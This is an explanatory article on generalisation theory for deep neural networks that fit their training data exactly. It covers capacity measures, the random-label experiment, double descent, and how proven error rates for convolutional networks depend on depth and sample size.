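# Generalisation bounds for deep networks that fit their training data exactly, and how their error rates depend on depth

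## Why is it surprising that a network which fits its training data exactly also predicts well?

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how well a predictor will do on new cases, given how well it did on its training examples. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the foundations of the subject in 1971. For decades the bounds matched common experience, which was that a predictor flexible enough to reproduce every training example, mistakes included, would do badly on new cases. Deep neural networks, which underlie current image recognition and language models, are often an exception. Many have more adjustable numbers than training examples and can be trained to reproduce every example exactly, yet they still predict new cases well. Theorists have argued for the past ten years over whether the established bounds can explain this.

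### ReLU networks

A neural network is a function built from units called neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a number called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Most theorems in this area assume the activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(x, 0), which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

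Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. The width of a network is the number of neurons in a layer. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, which are those between the input and the final weighted sum (authors' counts differ by one, which doesn't affect the results). The parameters are all the weights and biases, and their number, W, grows quickly with the size of the network. For example, a network that reads a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels (2,352 numbers), passes it through one hidden layer of 512 neurons and scores ten categories has 2,353 × 512 + 513 × 10 = 1,209,866 parameters.

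Training means finding good values for these parameters. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average error on the training data. The step size controls how far the parameters move each time.

### The regression problem and excess error

The theory mostly studies regression, the prediction of a number. There are n training samples (x, y), drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Each x is a list of d numbers, and y is the label to predict. In general x does not determine y. For example, two houses with the same floor area and address history can sell for different prices. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of y over all cases that share the same x. This average, as a function of x, is the regression function, written f₀ here.

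Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, starts from an identity that splits the expected squared error of any predictor f in two:

E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[(f₀(x) − y)²] + E[(f(x) − f₀(x))²]

The error f(x) − y is the sum of f(x) − f₀(x) and f₀(x) − y. When we square this sum and average it over new data, the cross term vanishes, because f₀(x) − y averages to zero for any given x. The average of (f₀(x) − y)² is the noise, which no predictor can remove. The average of (f(x) − f₀(x))² is the excess error, the amount by which f does worse than the best possible predictor. If the noise contributes 0.25 and a network's expected error on new data is 0.30, its excess error is 0.05. If the same network has zero error on its training data, it must have fitted the noise in that data too.

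### Convergence rates

The convergence rate is the speed at which excess error shrinks as the number of training examples, n, grows. At a rate of n^(−1/2), four times the data halves the excess error. Papers on this subject usually call it the "learning rate", which can be confusing because practitioners use that term for the unrelated step size of gradient descent. Zhou and Huo (2022) specify which meaning they intend in *Learning Ability of Interpolating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

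How fast can excess error fall? That depends on how smooth the regression function is. Call it r-smooth, for a whole number r, if its partial derivatives of order r − 1 exist and change at a bounded speed. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that the best rate any method can guarantee over all such functions is

n^(−2r/(2r+d))

(Stone measured the distance between f and f₀ without squaring it, which halves the exponent.) This is the minimax rate, meaning that for every method, neural or otherwise, there is some r-smooth function on which it does no better.

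With d = 10 and r = 8, the exponent is 16/26, so excess error falls as about n^(−0.615). Ten times as much data divides the error by 4.1, and halving it takes about three times as much data. With d = 10 and r = 1, the exponent drops to 1/6, and halving the error takes 64 times as much data. The error falls even more slowly when d is large. For an image of 2,352 numbers and r = 8, ten times as much data would reduce the excess error by about 1.5%.

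Networks do better than that on images, so images must have more structure than smoothness alone. Kohler describes one candidate from Johannes Schmidt-Hieber's 2020 work, in which the target function is a chain of smooth functions that each depend on only K inputs. Suitable networks then achieve the rate with K in place of d, up to logarithmic factors.

### The classical expectation

Suppose an analyst fits networks of growing size to the same n samples, each time choosing the network with the lowest average error on the training data. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. A very small network underfits, meaning that it cannot express anything close to f₀ and has high error on both training data and new data. The part of the error that comes from the limits of the class is the approximation error, which falls as the networks grow. But a larger class also contains more functions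 that agree with the n samples by accident, and the analyst cannot distinguish these from f₀ using the training data alone. The additional error from choosing by a finite sample is the sample error, which grows with the class. As network size increases, the sum of the two errors falls and then rises in a U shape, and the classical advice is to choose the size that minimises it.

*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard guarantee that the error of the chosen predictor is at most that of the best one in the class, plus a term of order √(capacity/n), where n is the number of training examples. Capacity measures how many different patterns the class can produce (pseudo-dimension and Rademacher complexity are two precise definitions), and for networks it is roughly the number of parameters. For the 1,209,866-parameter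 network above and 50,000 training images, the extra term is √24.2, or about 4.9. The guarantee is then that the error rate is within about 490 percentage points of the best, which is always true because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Such a bound is called vacuous.

The classical theory works well for networks of the size it recommends. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that empirical risk minimisation over ReLU networks reaches the minimax rate exactly, without the logarithmic factors in earlier proofs for general smoothness. The result requires width squared times depth squared times the logarithm of the width to grow in proportion to n^(d/(2r+d)). With d = 10 and r = 8 that is n^0.385, so ten times as much data increases this product by a factor of only about 2.4. When n is large, such a network has far fewer parameters than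 samples and cannot fit n noisy labels exactly.

A network is overparameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, and it interpolates if it fits every training example exactly, including those with noisy labels. An overparameterised network need not interpolate, and good prediction is easier to explain when it does not. Kohler proved that if an overparameterised network uses a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU and is trained by gradient descent for a suitable number of steps, the exponent of its error rate comes within any chosen small margin of the minimax exponent. The weights stay bounded throughout training, which keeps the network inside a class of limited capacity.

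Interpolation would be expected to harm prediction because an interpolating predictor returns the noisy label y itself at each training point. If the noise has variance 0.25, the predictor's squared distance from f₀ at those points averages 0.25. If the predictor also varies gradually between training points, much of this error carries over to new cases near them, and as n grows nearly every new case is near one. The excess error then settles at a constant above zero, however much data is added. To avoid this, the predictor would have to pass through every noisy label and return almost immediately to f₀ in between, which seemed implausible. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

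### The random-label experiment

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the difficulty hard to ignore. The researchers trained standard networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories such as dogs, ships and trucks. They trained once with the true labels and once with every training label replaced by a randomly chosen category, keeping the images, networks and step sizes the same.

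Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet. These are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The other two were plain networks with hidden layers of 512 neurons. All four had more than a million parameters. Without regularisation (extra measures to keep a network from fitting the data too closely), all four reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

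| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Test accuracy on random labels has to be about 10%, since there is nothing to learn. The surprising result is the training accuracy, in the column before it. The networks memorised 50,000 random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels, again with no retuning. The CIFAR10 networks even fitted images made of random pixels.

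Any bound that depends only on the network, the training procedure and n is the same for both runs. It must hold for the random labels, where Inception's training and test accuracy differ by 90 points, so it cannot guarantee a gap of less than 90 points for the true labels, where the actual gap is 14 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularisation explains why these networks predict well. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but the network already predicted well without them. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.84% with all the regularisers and 59.80% with none, though even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. They concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small gap between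 training and test error.

They also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs in d dimensions. The construction first projects the inputs onto a line, choosing a direction (d weights) in which no two of them coincide. It then places the thresholds of n neurons, one before each point along the line, so that the first point switches on one neuron, the second two, and so on. One can then solve for the n output weights in order, each correcting the prediction at one new point without changing the earlier ones. For the 50,000 cropped CIFAR10 images this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

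The experiment measures classification accuracy at a single sample size, so it cannot show convergence rates. The true labels of CIFAR10 are also mostly correct, and fitting correct labels exactly is much less puzzling than fitting wrong ones. The runs in which Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels are more relevant. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the fraction rose. They therefore learned from the remaining signal while memorising the noise, but we cannot tell from these runs how much of the increase in test error came from memorising wrong labels and how much from having fewer correct ones.

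Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished the work, with a survey of later research, as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They turned the experiment into a general test that rejects any proposed explanation of good prediction if it gives the same value on the natural data and the randomised data. By then theorists had produced tighter bounds and many studies of how gradient descent favours some solutions over others, but Zhang and colleagues still considered a full mathematical account a challenge.

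### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues studied how the U-shaped curve continues when the model grows past the point where it interpolates. They began with networks that have one hidden layer of fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the output weights. When many settings of the output weights fit the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest weights, the minimum-norm interpolant. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the test error traced the usual U and then climbed to a peak at 10,000 hidden neurons, the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit the data. The model at the peak was useless as a classifier. Beyond the peak the error fell again and ended up lower than at the bottom of the U, forming the double descent curve.

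Their explanation is that at the threshold there is essentially one way to fit the data, usually an erratic one. With more neurons there are more ways to fit it, and the one with the smallest weights gets smoother. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, going from 40 random neurons to 4,000 cut the (scaled) size of the weights from about 695 to about 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother. They found a similar error curve for a network with all its weights trained on 4,000 digit images. With ten outputs per image, the threshold for that network is near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons.

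It is less clear how much this matters for networks in use. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the second descent is no longer expected when training stops early, and is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size. The number of parameters may also be a poor measure of complexity for such models.

Some researchers deny that there was ever a mystery. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces both the harmless fitting of noise and double descent with simple linear models, including a degree-150 polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher-order terms. Wilson grants that Rademacher complexity cannot explain these effects but holds that older bounds, which are tighter for more compressible networks, can. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation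 and Occam's Razor*, doubt explanations of this kind. They argue that classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to good prediction, whereas the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the single network that training returns, which no theorem connects to good prediction. The bounds Wilson relies on are theorems that apply to single networks, but they don't explain why training should produce a compressible one.

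The first question is whether capacity and the concentration of averages (the tendency of an average over many independent samples to be close to its expected value) can explain why networks that fit their training data exactly also predict well.

The second concerns depth. Nagler's condition limits width and depth in the same way, and the networks people train are often far deeper than any such limit allows. For one family of convolutional networks with depth near n^(1/3), Zhou and Huo proved a rate of about n^(−1/3). At d = 10 and r = 8, that exponent is little more than half the minimax exponent, and their guarantee gets weaker as depth approaches n^(1/2). Does excess error really fall more slowly in deeper networks, or do only the proven bounds get weaker?

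## How do capacity and concentration arguments bound a network's error?

### One network, fixed before anyone sees the data

Take a classifier that somebody fixed in advance, and count its mistakes on n new samples. Each sample contributes 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the contributions are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than t is at most

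2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting this bound to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(log 40 / (2n)), with the natural logarithm. For n = 50,000, t is 0.0061, so with 95% confidence the observed error rate lies within about 0.6 percentage points of the true one. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of parameters or layers.

This is why test sets give reliable estimates of error. Training on CIFAR-10 ends before anyone looks at the 10,000 test images, so the trained network counts as fixed, and its test error is within about 1.4 percentage points of its true error. We can therefore tell from a test set that an interpolating network predicts well. The theory is meant to explain why, using only the training data and the way the network was chosen.

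### Choosing by looking at the data

Suppose 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses at random. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of them does. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any guesser we choose in advance, but not for one we choose afterwards because they got all ten right, since their true success rate is still 50%.

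Training picks a network in the same way, from a vastly larger set of candidates. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and true error are close for every function in the class at once. Such a guarantee covers whichever network training picks. For a finite class of N functions, Petersen and Zech derive it by adding up the failure probabilities of all N, which is known as a union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class then has a gap between training and true error of at most

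√((log N + log(2/δ)) / (2n))

The bound on the gap between training error and true error depends on the number of classifiers in the class only through its logarithm. With 50,000 samples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 1.0 percentage points for a class of 1,000 classifiers and 1.3 points for a million.

The bound is still too loose to be useful for large neural networks. The network with three hidden layers in the random-label experiment has 1,735,178 parameters. With 32 bits per parameter, the class contains 2 to the power 55.5 million networks, and the formula gives a gap of about 1,960 percentage points. At this sample size, the guarantee drops below 100 points only for networks with fewer than about 4,500 parameters.

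### Three measures of capacity

In the mathematics the weights are real numbers, so N is infinite and log N needs a finite replacement.

The **covering number** of a class at scale ε is the smallest number of functions needed to put every function in the class within ε of one of them. Take the lines f(x) = ax for x between 0 and 1, with slopes between −1 and 1. Two of these lines differ by at most the difference between their slopes, so ten lines with slopes −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9 cover the class at scale 0.1. The union bound controls the error of these ten lines, and every other line has nearly the same error as one of them. With q such parameters the cover needs about 10^q functions, so the logarithm of the covering number grows in proportion to q.

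Petersen and Zech cover a class of ReLU networks by laying a grid over the weights. Rounding a weight in the first layer changes that layer's output slightly, and each later layer can magnify the change by a factor of up to 2B × width, where B is the largest weight allowed. The grid has to be finer by that factor for every layer. The logarithm of the covering number is then at most about

W·log(W/ε) + W·L·log(2B × width)

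so depth multiplies the number of parameters. The formula needs a limit B on the weights, which ordinary training doesn't impose.

The **pseudo-dimension** of a class of functions is the largest number of points for which we can choose thresholds, one per point, so that functions in the class go above and below them in every combination. For lines f(x) = ax + b, it is 2. Some line passes through any two values at any two points, so all four combinations are possible. With three points, the line's value at the middle one is a weighted average of its values at the other two, so either "above, below, above" or "below, above, below" is impossible, whatever the thresholds.

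Here the pseudo-dimension equals the number of parameters, but it need not. The functions sin(wx) have one parameter but infinite pseudo-dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any pattern at suitably placed points. The corresponding count for classifiers is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which equals the pseudo-dimension for networks of a fixed architecture. Zhou and Huo use the pseudo-dimension because it does not depend on any limit on the weights. If we compare functions only at the n sample points, the logarithm of the covering number is at most about the pseudo-dimension times log(1/ε), however large the weights are.

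**Rademacher complexity.** Toss a fair coin for each sample to get a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1. Find the function in the class that agrees best with the signs, and average the agreement over all possible tosses:

R = average over σ of max over h of (1/n)·Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)

A class with a single function has Rademacher complexity R = 0. A class with two functions, one always +1 and the other always −1, can match whichever random sign came up more often, which gives R of about 0.08 with 100 samples. A class that can reproduce every pattern of signs has R = 1, the largest possible value for functions with values between −1 and 1. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody can compute R exactly for a large network, because doing so requires maximising over all settings of the weights.

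Random signs enter because of a thought experiment. Imagine a second sample of the same size. The gap between training error and true error is roughly the difference between a classifier's errors on the two samples. Swapping the i-th members of the two samples makes no difference to the probabilities, so we may decide each swap by a coin toss, and each swap flips the sign of one term in the difference. A class can therefore have a large gap only if some of its functions can line up with random signs. For two categories, the resulting theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

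true error ≤ training error + R + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

where R is now also averaged over samples.

### From capacity to excess error

These tools give a convergence rate once we split the excess error into parts. Let f̂ be the network that empirical risk minimisation returns and g any fixed network in the class, such as the one closest to the regression function f₀. Write E(f) for the expected squared error of f and Eₙ(f) for its average squared error on the training samples. Zhou and Huo bound the excess error E(f̂) − E(f₀) by the sum of three terms:

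| Term | Formula | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | E(g) − E(f₀) | How well the class can express f₀ |
| Sampling fluctuation of g | {Eₙ(g) − Eₙ(f₀)} − {E(g) − E(f₀)} | Bernstein's inequality |
| Sampling fluctuation of f̂ | {E(f̂) − E(f₀)} − {Eₙ(f̂) − Eₙ(f₀)} | A covering-number inequality |

The three formulas add up to the excess error plus Eₙ(g) − Eₙ(f̂). That difference cannot be negative, because f̂ has the lowest training error in the class, so the sum is an upper bound on the excess error. The sample error is the sum of the two fluctuations.

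The network g does not depend on the data, so a concentration inequality for one fixed function is enough. Bernstein's inequality improves on Hoeffding's by using the variance σ². For independent quantities that stay within B of their expected value, the probability that the average exceeds its expected value by more than η is at most

exp(−nη² / (2(σ² + Bη/3)))

The 0–1 loss of a fixed classifier that is wrong 1% of the time has a variance of only 0.0099. With 50,000 samples, using this variance shrinks the 95% margin of error from 0.61 points to 0.12. In the regression problem, the quantity to average is (g(x) − y)² − (f₀(x) − y)², which is small wherever g is close to f₀, so its average fluctuates little when g is accurate.

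The network f̂ does depend on the data, so its fluctuation needs a guarantee for the whole class. Zhou and Huo assume labels between −M and M and clip the networks' outputs to the same range. With high probability, every f in the class then satisfies

{E(f) − E(f₀)} − {Eₙ(f) − Eₙ(f₀)} ≤ ½·(α + 1/n + E(f) − E(f₀))

where α is of order M⁴ times the logarithm of the covering number, divided by n. Half of the excess error appears on the right, and we can move it to the left. What remains is a sample error of order capacity/n, up to logarithmic factors, where the simpler argument gave √(capacity/n). With a capacity of 1,000 and 50,000 samples, those are 0.02 and 0.14.

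Variance explains the improvement. If f has excess error v, the variance of the quantity being averaged is at most 16M²v. The fluctuation over the class is then of order √(M²v × capacity/n), which is smaller than v once v exceeds a multiple of M² × capacity/n. Any function with a larger excess error than that will probably also have a higher training error than f₀, so empirical risk minimisation will reject it. The inequality that Zhou and Huo use is useful for finding rates, but its constants are so large that it is nearly useless for certifying a particular network's error. With M = 1 and n = 50,000, it gives an α above 1 once the logarithm of the covering number passes about 20.

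Capacity also limits the approximation error from below. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, proved that for some r-smooth target the squared error of the best ReLU network is at least of order (WL)^(−2r/d), up to logarithms. If we treat WL as the capacity and ignore logarithms, the best total comes from minimising

capacity/n + capacity^(−2r/d)

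The two terms are equal when the capacity is n^(d/(2r+d)). Each is then n^(−2r/(2r+d)), which is Stone's minimax rate. Nagler's condition on width and depth gives the network that capacity.

### Why depth multiplies capacity

The sharpest general result on the capacity of ReLU networks is by Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. Let D(W, L) be the largest pseudo-dimension of any such network with W parameters and L layers, counting the output layer. For some constants c and C,

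c·WL·log(W/L) ≤ D(W, L) ≤ C·WL·log W

The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor unless the depth is nearly as large as the number of parameters, which never happens in practice.

The proof of the upper bound counts sign patterns layer by layer. Fix m inputs and treat the weights as the variables. The total that reaches a first-layer neuron, for a given input, is a linear function of that neuron's weights, and the neuron is on or off according to its sign. A classical lemma limits how many on/off patterns these totals can produce, and so divides the space of all weights into a limited number of regions with one pattern each. Inside a region every first-layer neuron is either zero or linear in its weights, so the total that reaches a second-layer neuron is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights of both layers. The lemma applies again and divides each region further. At layer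 i the number of regions grows by a factor of at most

2·(2e·m·kᵢ·i / Wᵢ)^Wᵢ

where kᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i and Wᵢ is the number of parameters in all layers up to and including i. The exponents add up to at most WL, because a weight in the first layer counts again at every later layer. To go above and below thresholds in every combination at m points, the network needs 2^m patterns, so m can be at most of order WL·log W.

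The depth factor arises because a ReLU neuron that is on passes forward a value that depends on its exact weights. If each neuron instead output 0 or 1, the first layer's outputs would be constant inside a region, and the second layer's totals would depend only on the second layer's own weights. Each weight would count once, and the capacity would be of order W·log W at any depth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives this bound for networks of 0/1 neurons.

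The same effect appears in ReLU networks with a single input, which compute functions made of straight segments. Two neurons can produce a tent that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of an interval and falls back to 0 over the second. Passing the output through another tent doubles the number of segments. Ten layers of two neurons therefore produce 1,024 segments, while one hidden layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21. Bartlett and colleagues show that the logarithm of the number of segments grows at most as fast as L·log(W/L).

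The matching lower bound uses a construction that stores many labels in the binary digits of each weight. Suppose there are 10,000 weights with 20 binary digits each, and each input specifies one weight and one digit position. The first layer selects the weight, the next layers extract its digits four at a time, and the network outputs the specified digit. The network has 28 layers and 11,332 parameters, and it can give any of the 2^200,000 possible labellings to 200,000 inputs.

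These inputs are specially designed, and a large pseudo-dimension only requires that the network can fit some set of points this flexibly. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) proves a similar result for arbitrary points that are not too close together. If the labels come from a limited set of values, a network can fit any n such points once width squared times depth squared is of order n, up to logarithmic factors. At constant width, this takes only about √(n·log n) parameters. If the labels are arbitrary real numbers, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to n. So a classifier with fewer parameters than samples may still interpolate, and the capacity WL·log W is a better guide to whether it can than W alone.

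### Where interpolation breaks the argument

If a class can fit every pattern of ±1 labels on the sample, then for every set of n coin tosses, some function in the class matches all of them. The Rademacher complexity R is then exactly 1, so the bound on the true error is the training error plus 1, which is at least 100%. Zhang and colleagues drew this conclusion from their random-label experiment.

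One run of that experiment shows, with 95% confidence, that R on these images is at least 0.989. Grouping the ten random categories into two sets of five, labelled +1 and −1, turns the labels into 50,000 fair coin tosses, which the network with three hidden layers reproduced exactly. Changing one toss changes the best achievable agreement between network and labels by at most 2/n, where n is the number of images, so the best agreement is almost the same for nearly all sets of tosses. The resulting guarantee is that a two-category version of the network errs at most about 99% of the time, whereas guessing errs 50% of the time.

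The regression argument fails for a network that interpolates because its split of the error drops the difference Eₙ(g) − Eₙ(f̂). If the noise has variance 0.25 and f̂ fits every noisy label exactly, then Eₙ(f̂) is 0 while Eₙ(f₀) is about 0.25. The sampling fluctuation of f̂ therefore equals its excess error plus 0.25, so no valid bound on that term can fall below 0.25, even if the excess error is zero. The dropped difference may be small for a network that doesn't interpolate, but here it is about 0.25 and would have cancelled the extra 0.25.

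### The numbers for a real network

The same network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons can serve for the arithmetic. With one output instead of ten, to match the theorem, it has W = 1,730,561 parameters and L = 4 layers, counting the output layer. Bartlett and colleagues give an upper bound with explicit constants:

L + S·log₂(4eR′·log₂(2eR′))

S, the sum of the Wᵢ, is 6,132,737. R′, the sum over layers of the layer's number times its width, is 512 × (1 + 2 + 3) + 4 = 3,076. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most about 116 million, and the network had 50,000 training images.

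For a class of VC dimension k and n training examples, Petersen and Zech bound the generalisation gap by √(2k·log(en/k)/n), plus a small term for the confidence level. This bound falls below 100 percentage points only when n exceeds about 5.4k. For k = 116 million, that requires about 620 million images, over 12,000 times as many as CIFAR10 has.

The true capacity may be smaller than this upper limit, but probably not by enough to help. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters. Even with k at 1.7 million, the guarantee would need about 9 million images. They add that a first layer of 72 neurons, which has 56,520 parameters, is already too large for MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each.

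This measure is no more useful for more accurate networks such as ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes figures for several ResNets on CIFAR10. The 56-layer version has 851,000 parameters and a WL·log W of about 650 million. It fitted its training data exactly and had a test error of 6.4%, but √(capacity/n) comes to about 11,400 percentage points. Between the 20-layer and 74-layer versions, WL·log W rose more than 17-fold, while the gap between training and test error fell from 7.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

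A vacuous bound gives no reason to expect the network to fail. Petersen and Zech stress that their own upper bounds do not prove that learning is impossible for overparameterised networks.

There are also lower bounds on error. For any class of VC dimension k and any learning method, there is a data distribution on which the method's error exceeds that of the best function in the class by more than √(k/(320n)), with probability at least 1/64. When k equals n, that is 5.6 percentage points. The distribution can depend on the class, the method and n, so real image data need not resemble it. The failure of these particular upper bounds also doesn't mean that every bound must fail. Dziugaite and Roy found that bounds based on the size of the weights were also vacuous for networks trained in the ordinary way, but they caution that informative bounds might still exist under the same or similar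 assumptions.

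## How deep should a network be for a given number of samples?

Capacity bounds are vacuous for an interpolating network, but when a network is small compared with the sample, they can be used to choose its size by minimising the sum of approximation error and sample error. If every layer has the same small number of parameters, only the depth is left to choose, and the minimisation gives a formula for depth in terms of the sample size n.

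### Networks that grow only in depth

Zhou and Huo derived such a formula for a simple kind of convolutional network. Each layer slides a filter of s + 1 weights along a list of numbers, and each output is a weighted sum of at most s + 1 neighbouring inputs. The filter runs past both ends of the list, so the output is s numbers longer than the input. With d = 10 and s = 2, the first layer produces 12 numbers, the second 14 and the hundredth 210. The layer then subtracts a bias from each number and applies the ReLU. The biases in a layer are all equal except near the ends of the list, so only 2s − 1 of them are different. Together with the s + 1 weights, that makes 3s parameters per layer, however long the list is.

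Only the last layer has unrestricted biases. With 100 layers, the example network has 1,018 parameters, including the weights of the final sum. A fully connected network with the same widths, in which each neuron has its own weight for every neuron in the layer before, would have about 1.55 million.

The theorem assumes that the labels lie between −M and M, with M at least 1, and that each of the d input coordinates lies between −1 and 1. The regression function f₀ must have square-integrable partial derivatives up to order r, where r is a whole number greater than 2 + d/2. When d = 10, the smallest permitted r is 8. For an image of 2,352 numbers, it is 1,179, far more smoothness than one would expect of a real image problem.

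The theorem covers the network that empirical risk minimisation returns, with its outputs clipped to the range of the labels. The weights can be arbitrarily large. The theorem assumes we have found this network, but gradient descent may not find it.

### The three terms of the bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most a constant times

(L²·log L·log n)/n + 1/√n + (log L)/L

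There is also a factor of 1 + log(2/δ)/√n, which is close to 1 when n is large.

The term (log L)/L is the approximation error. Ding-Xuan Zhou proved in 2020 that some network of depth L in this family stays within a multiple of √(log L)·L^(−1/2−1/d) of f₀ at every input. Squaring gives (log L)·L^(−1−2/d), and Zhou and Huo simplify the exponent of L to −1. The smoothness r appears in neither exponent, so the guarantee is the same for a target with r = 50 as for one with r = 8, apart from the constant. Zhou's result also requires at least 2d/(s − 1) layers, which is 20 layers for d = 10 and s = 2. For shallower networks, the proof instead uses the fact that clipped predictions are off by at most 2M.

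The term 1/√n mostly comes from how the proof arranges its terms. The confidence level adds an error of order log(2/δ)/n, which the proof writes as 1/√n times log(2/δ)/√n so that the confidence level can go into the common factor. The 1/√n term also covers the fluctuation of the fixed comparison network. If that network is within e of f₀ everywhere, Bernstein's inequality gives a fluctuation of order e/√n. The proof has e² in place of e at this step, which looks like a slip, but this doesn't affect the result because e/√n is at most (e² + 1/n)/2 and the bound already contains terms of both sizes. As long as L is below √n, 1/√n is smaller than (log L)/L, so it doesn't determine the rate.

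That leaves the first term, which is the sample error, or capacity divided by n.

### Why capacity grows like L²

Zhou and Huo bound the pseudo-dimension by extending the region-counting argument of Bartlett and colleagues to networks that reuse their weights. A filter weight that acts at 200 positions is still one variable, so it counts once in its own layer. It counts again at every later layer, as a weight does in a fully connected network.

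In the 100-layer example, the first layer has six parameters, which count 101 times each, while those in the fiftieth layer count 52 times each. The total over all layers is 31,524, although the network has only 1,018 parameters. For general L, the total is about 3s·(1 + 2 + … + L), or 1.5·s·L². Doubling the depth doubles both the number of parameters and the number of times the average parameter counts, so the capacity quadruples.

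The logarithms come from the same calculation. The pseudo-dimension contains a factor of about log L, and converting it to a covering number at a scale of about 1/n adds a factor of log n.

L² is only an upper bound here. The matching lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues applies to the most flexible network with a given number of parameters and layers, and a network with one short filter per layer may be much less flexible.

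### The rate as a function of depth

Now let the depth be a power of the sample size, L = n^α. Without logarithms, the capacity term is n^(2α−1), the middle term is n^(−1/2) and the approximation term is n^(−α). The sum shrinks as slowly as its slowest term. Since α is below 1/2, the middle term is never the slowest, and the rate is

n^(−min{1−2α, α})

multiplied by at most (log n)². The two exponents are equal when 1 − 2α = α, so the best choice is α = 1/3 and the best rate is n^(−1/3). For a million samples the two competing terms are as follows, again without logarithms or constants.

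| α | Layers | Capacity term | Approximation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.000016 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.00025 | 0.063 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 252 | 0.063 | 0.0040 |
| 0.45 | 502 | 0.25 | 0.0020 |

The guarantee is about 0.25 for both 4 layers and 502. The shallow network cannot express the target well enough (and with d = 10, the theorem covers four layers only if s is at least 6). The deep one can express it to within 0.002, but its class is so large that the bound does not rule out a badly chosen function. Too much depth weakens the guarantee more than too little. Going from 100 layers to 200 raises the capacity term to 0.04, while going from 100 to 50 raises the approximation term only to 0.02.

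At 1,000 layers, which is √n, the capacity term reaches 1 and the theorem no longer applies. Zhou and Huo say they have no rate for α of 1/2 or more, which they attribute to the pseudo-dimension bound. All of these figures are upper bounds on the error, so a 502-layer network may do far better than 0.25.

### Logarithms and constants

The factor (log n)² matters at realistic sample sizes. For a million samples it is 191, so the best guarantee is about 1.9 rather than 0.01. If M = 1, a predictor that always returns zero has an excess error of at most 1, and (log n)²·n^(−1/3) stays above 1 until n is about 24 million.

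The constant is much worse. The proof gives it explicitly, and one of its parts is

4c·M⁴·log(M + 1)·d·log d

where c is at least 2^15. (The theorem describes the constant as independent of d, but this formula contains d·log d.) With M = 1 and d = 10 this part exceeds 2 million, and the final bound multiplies it by 6. The guarantee would then drop below 1 only with more than 10^32 samples. So the theorem is useful as a statement about how quickly error falls, but it can't certify any network that somebody might train.

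### Where the convolutional bound loses ground

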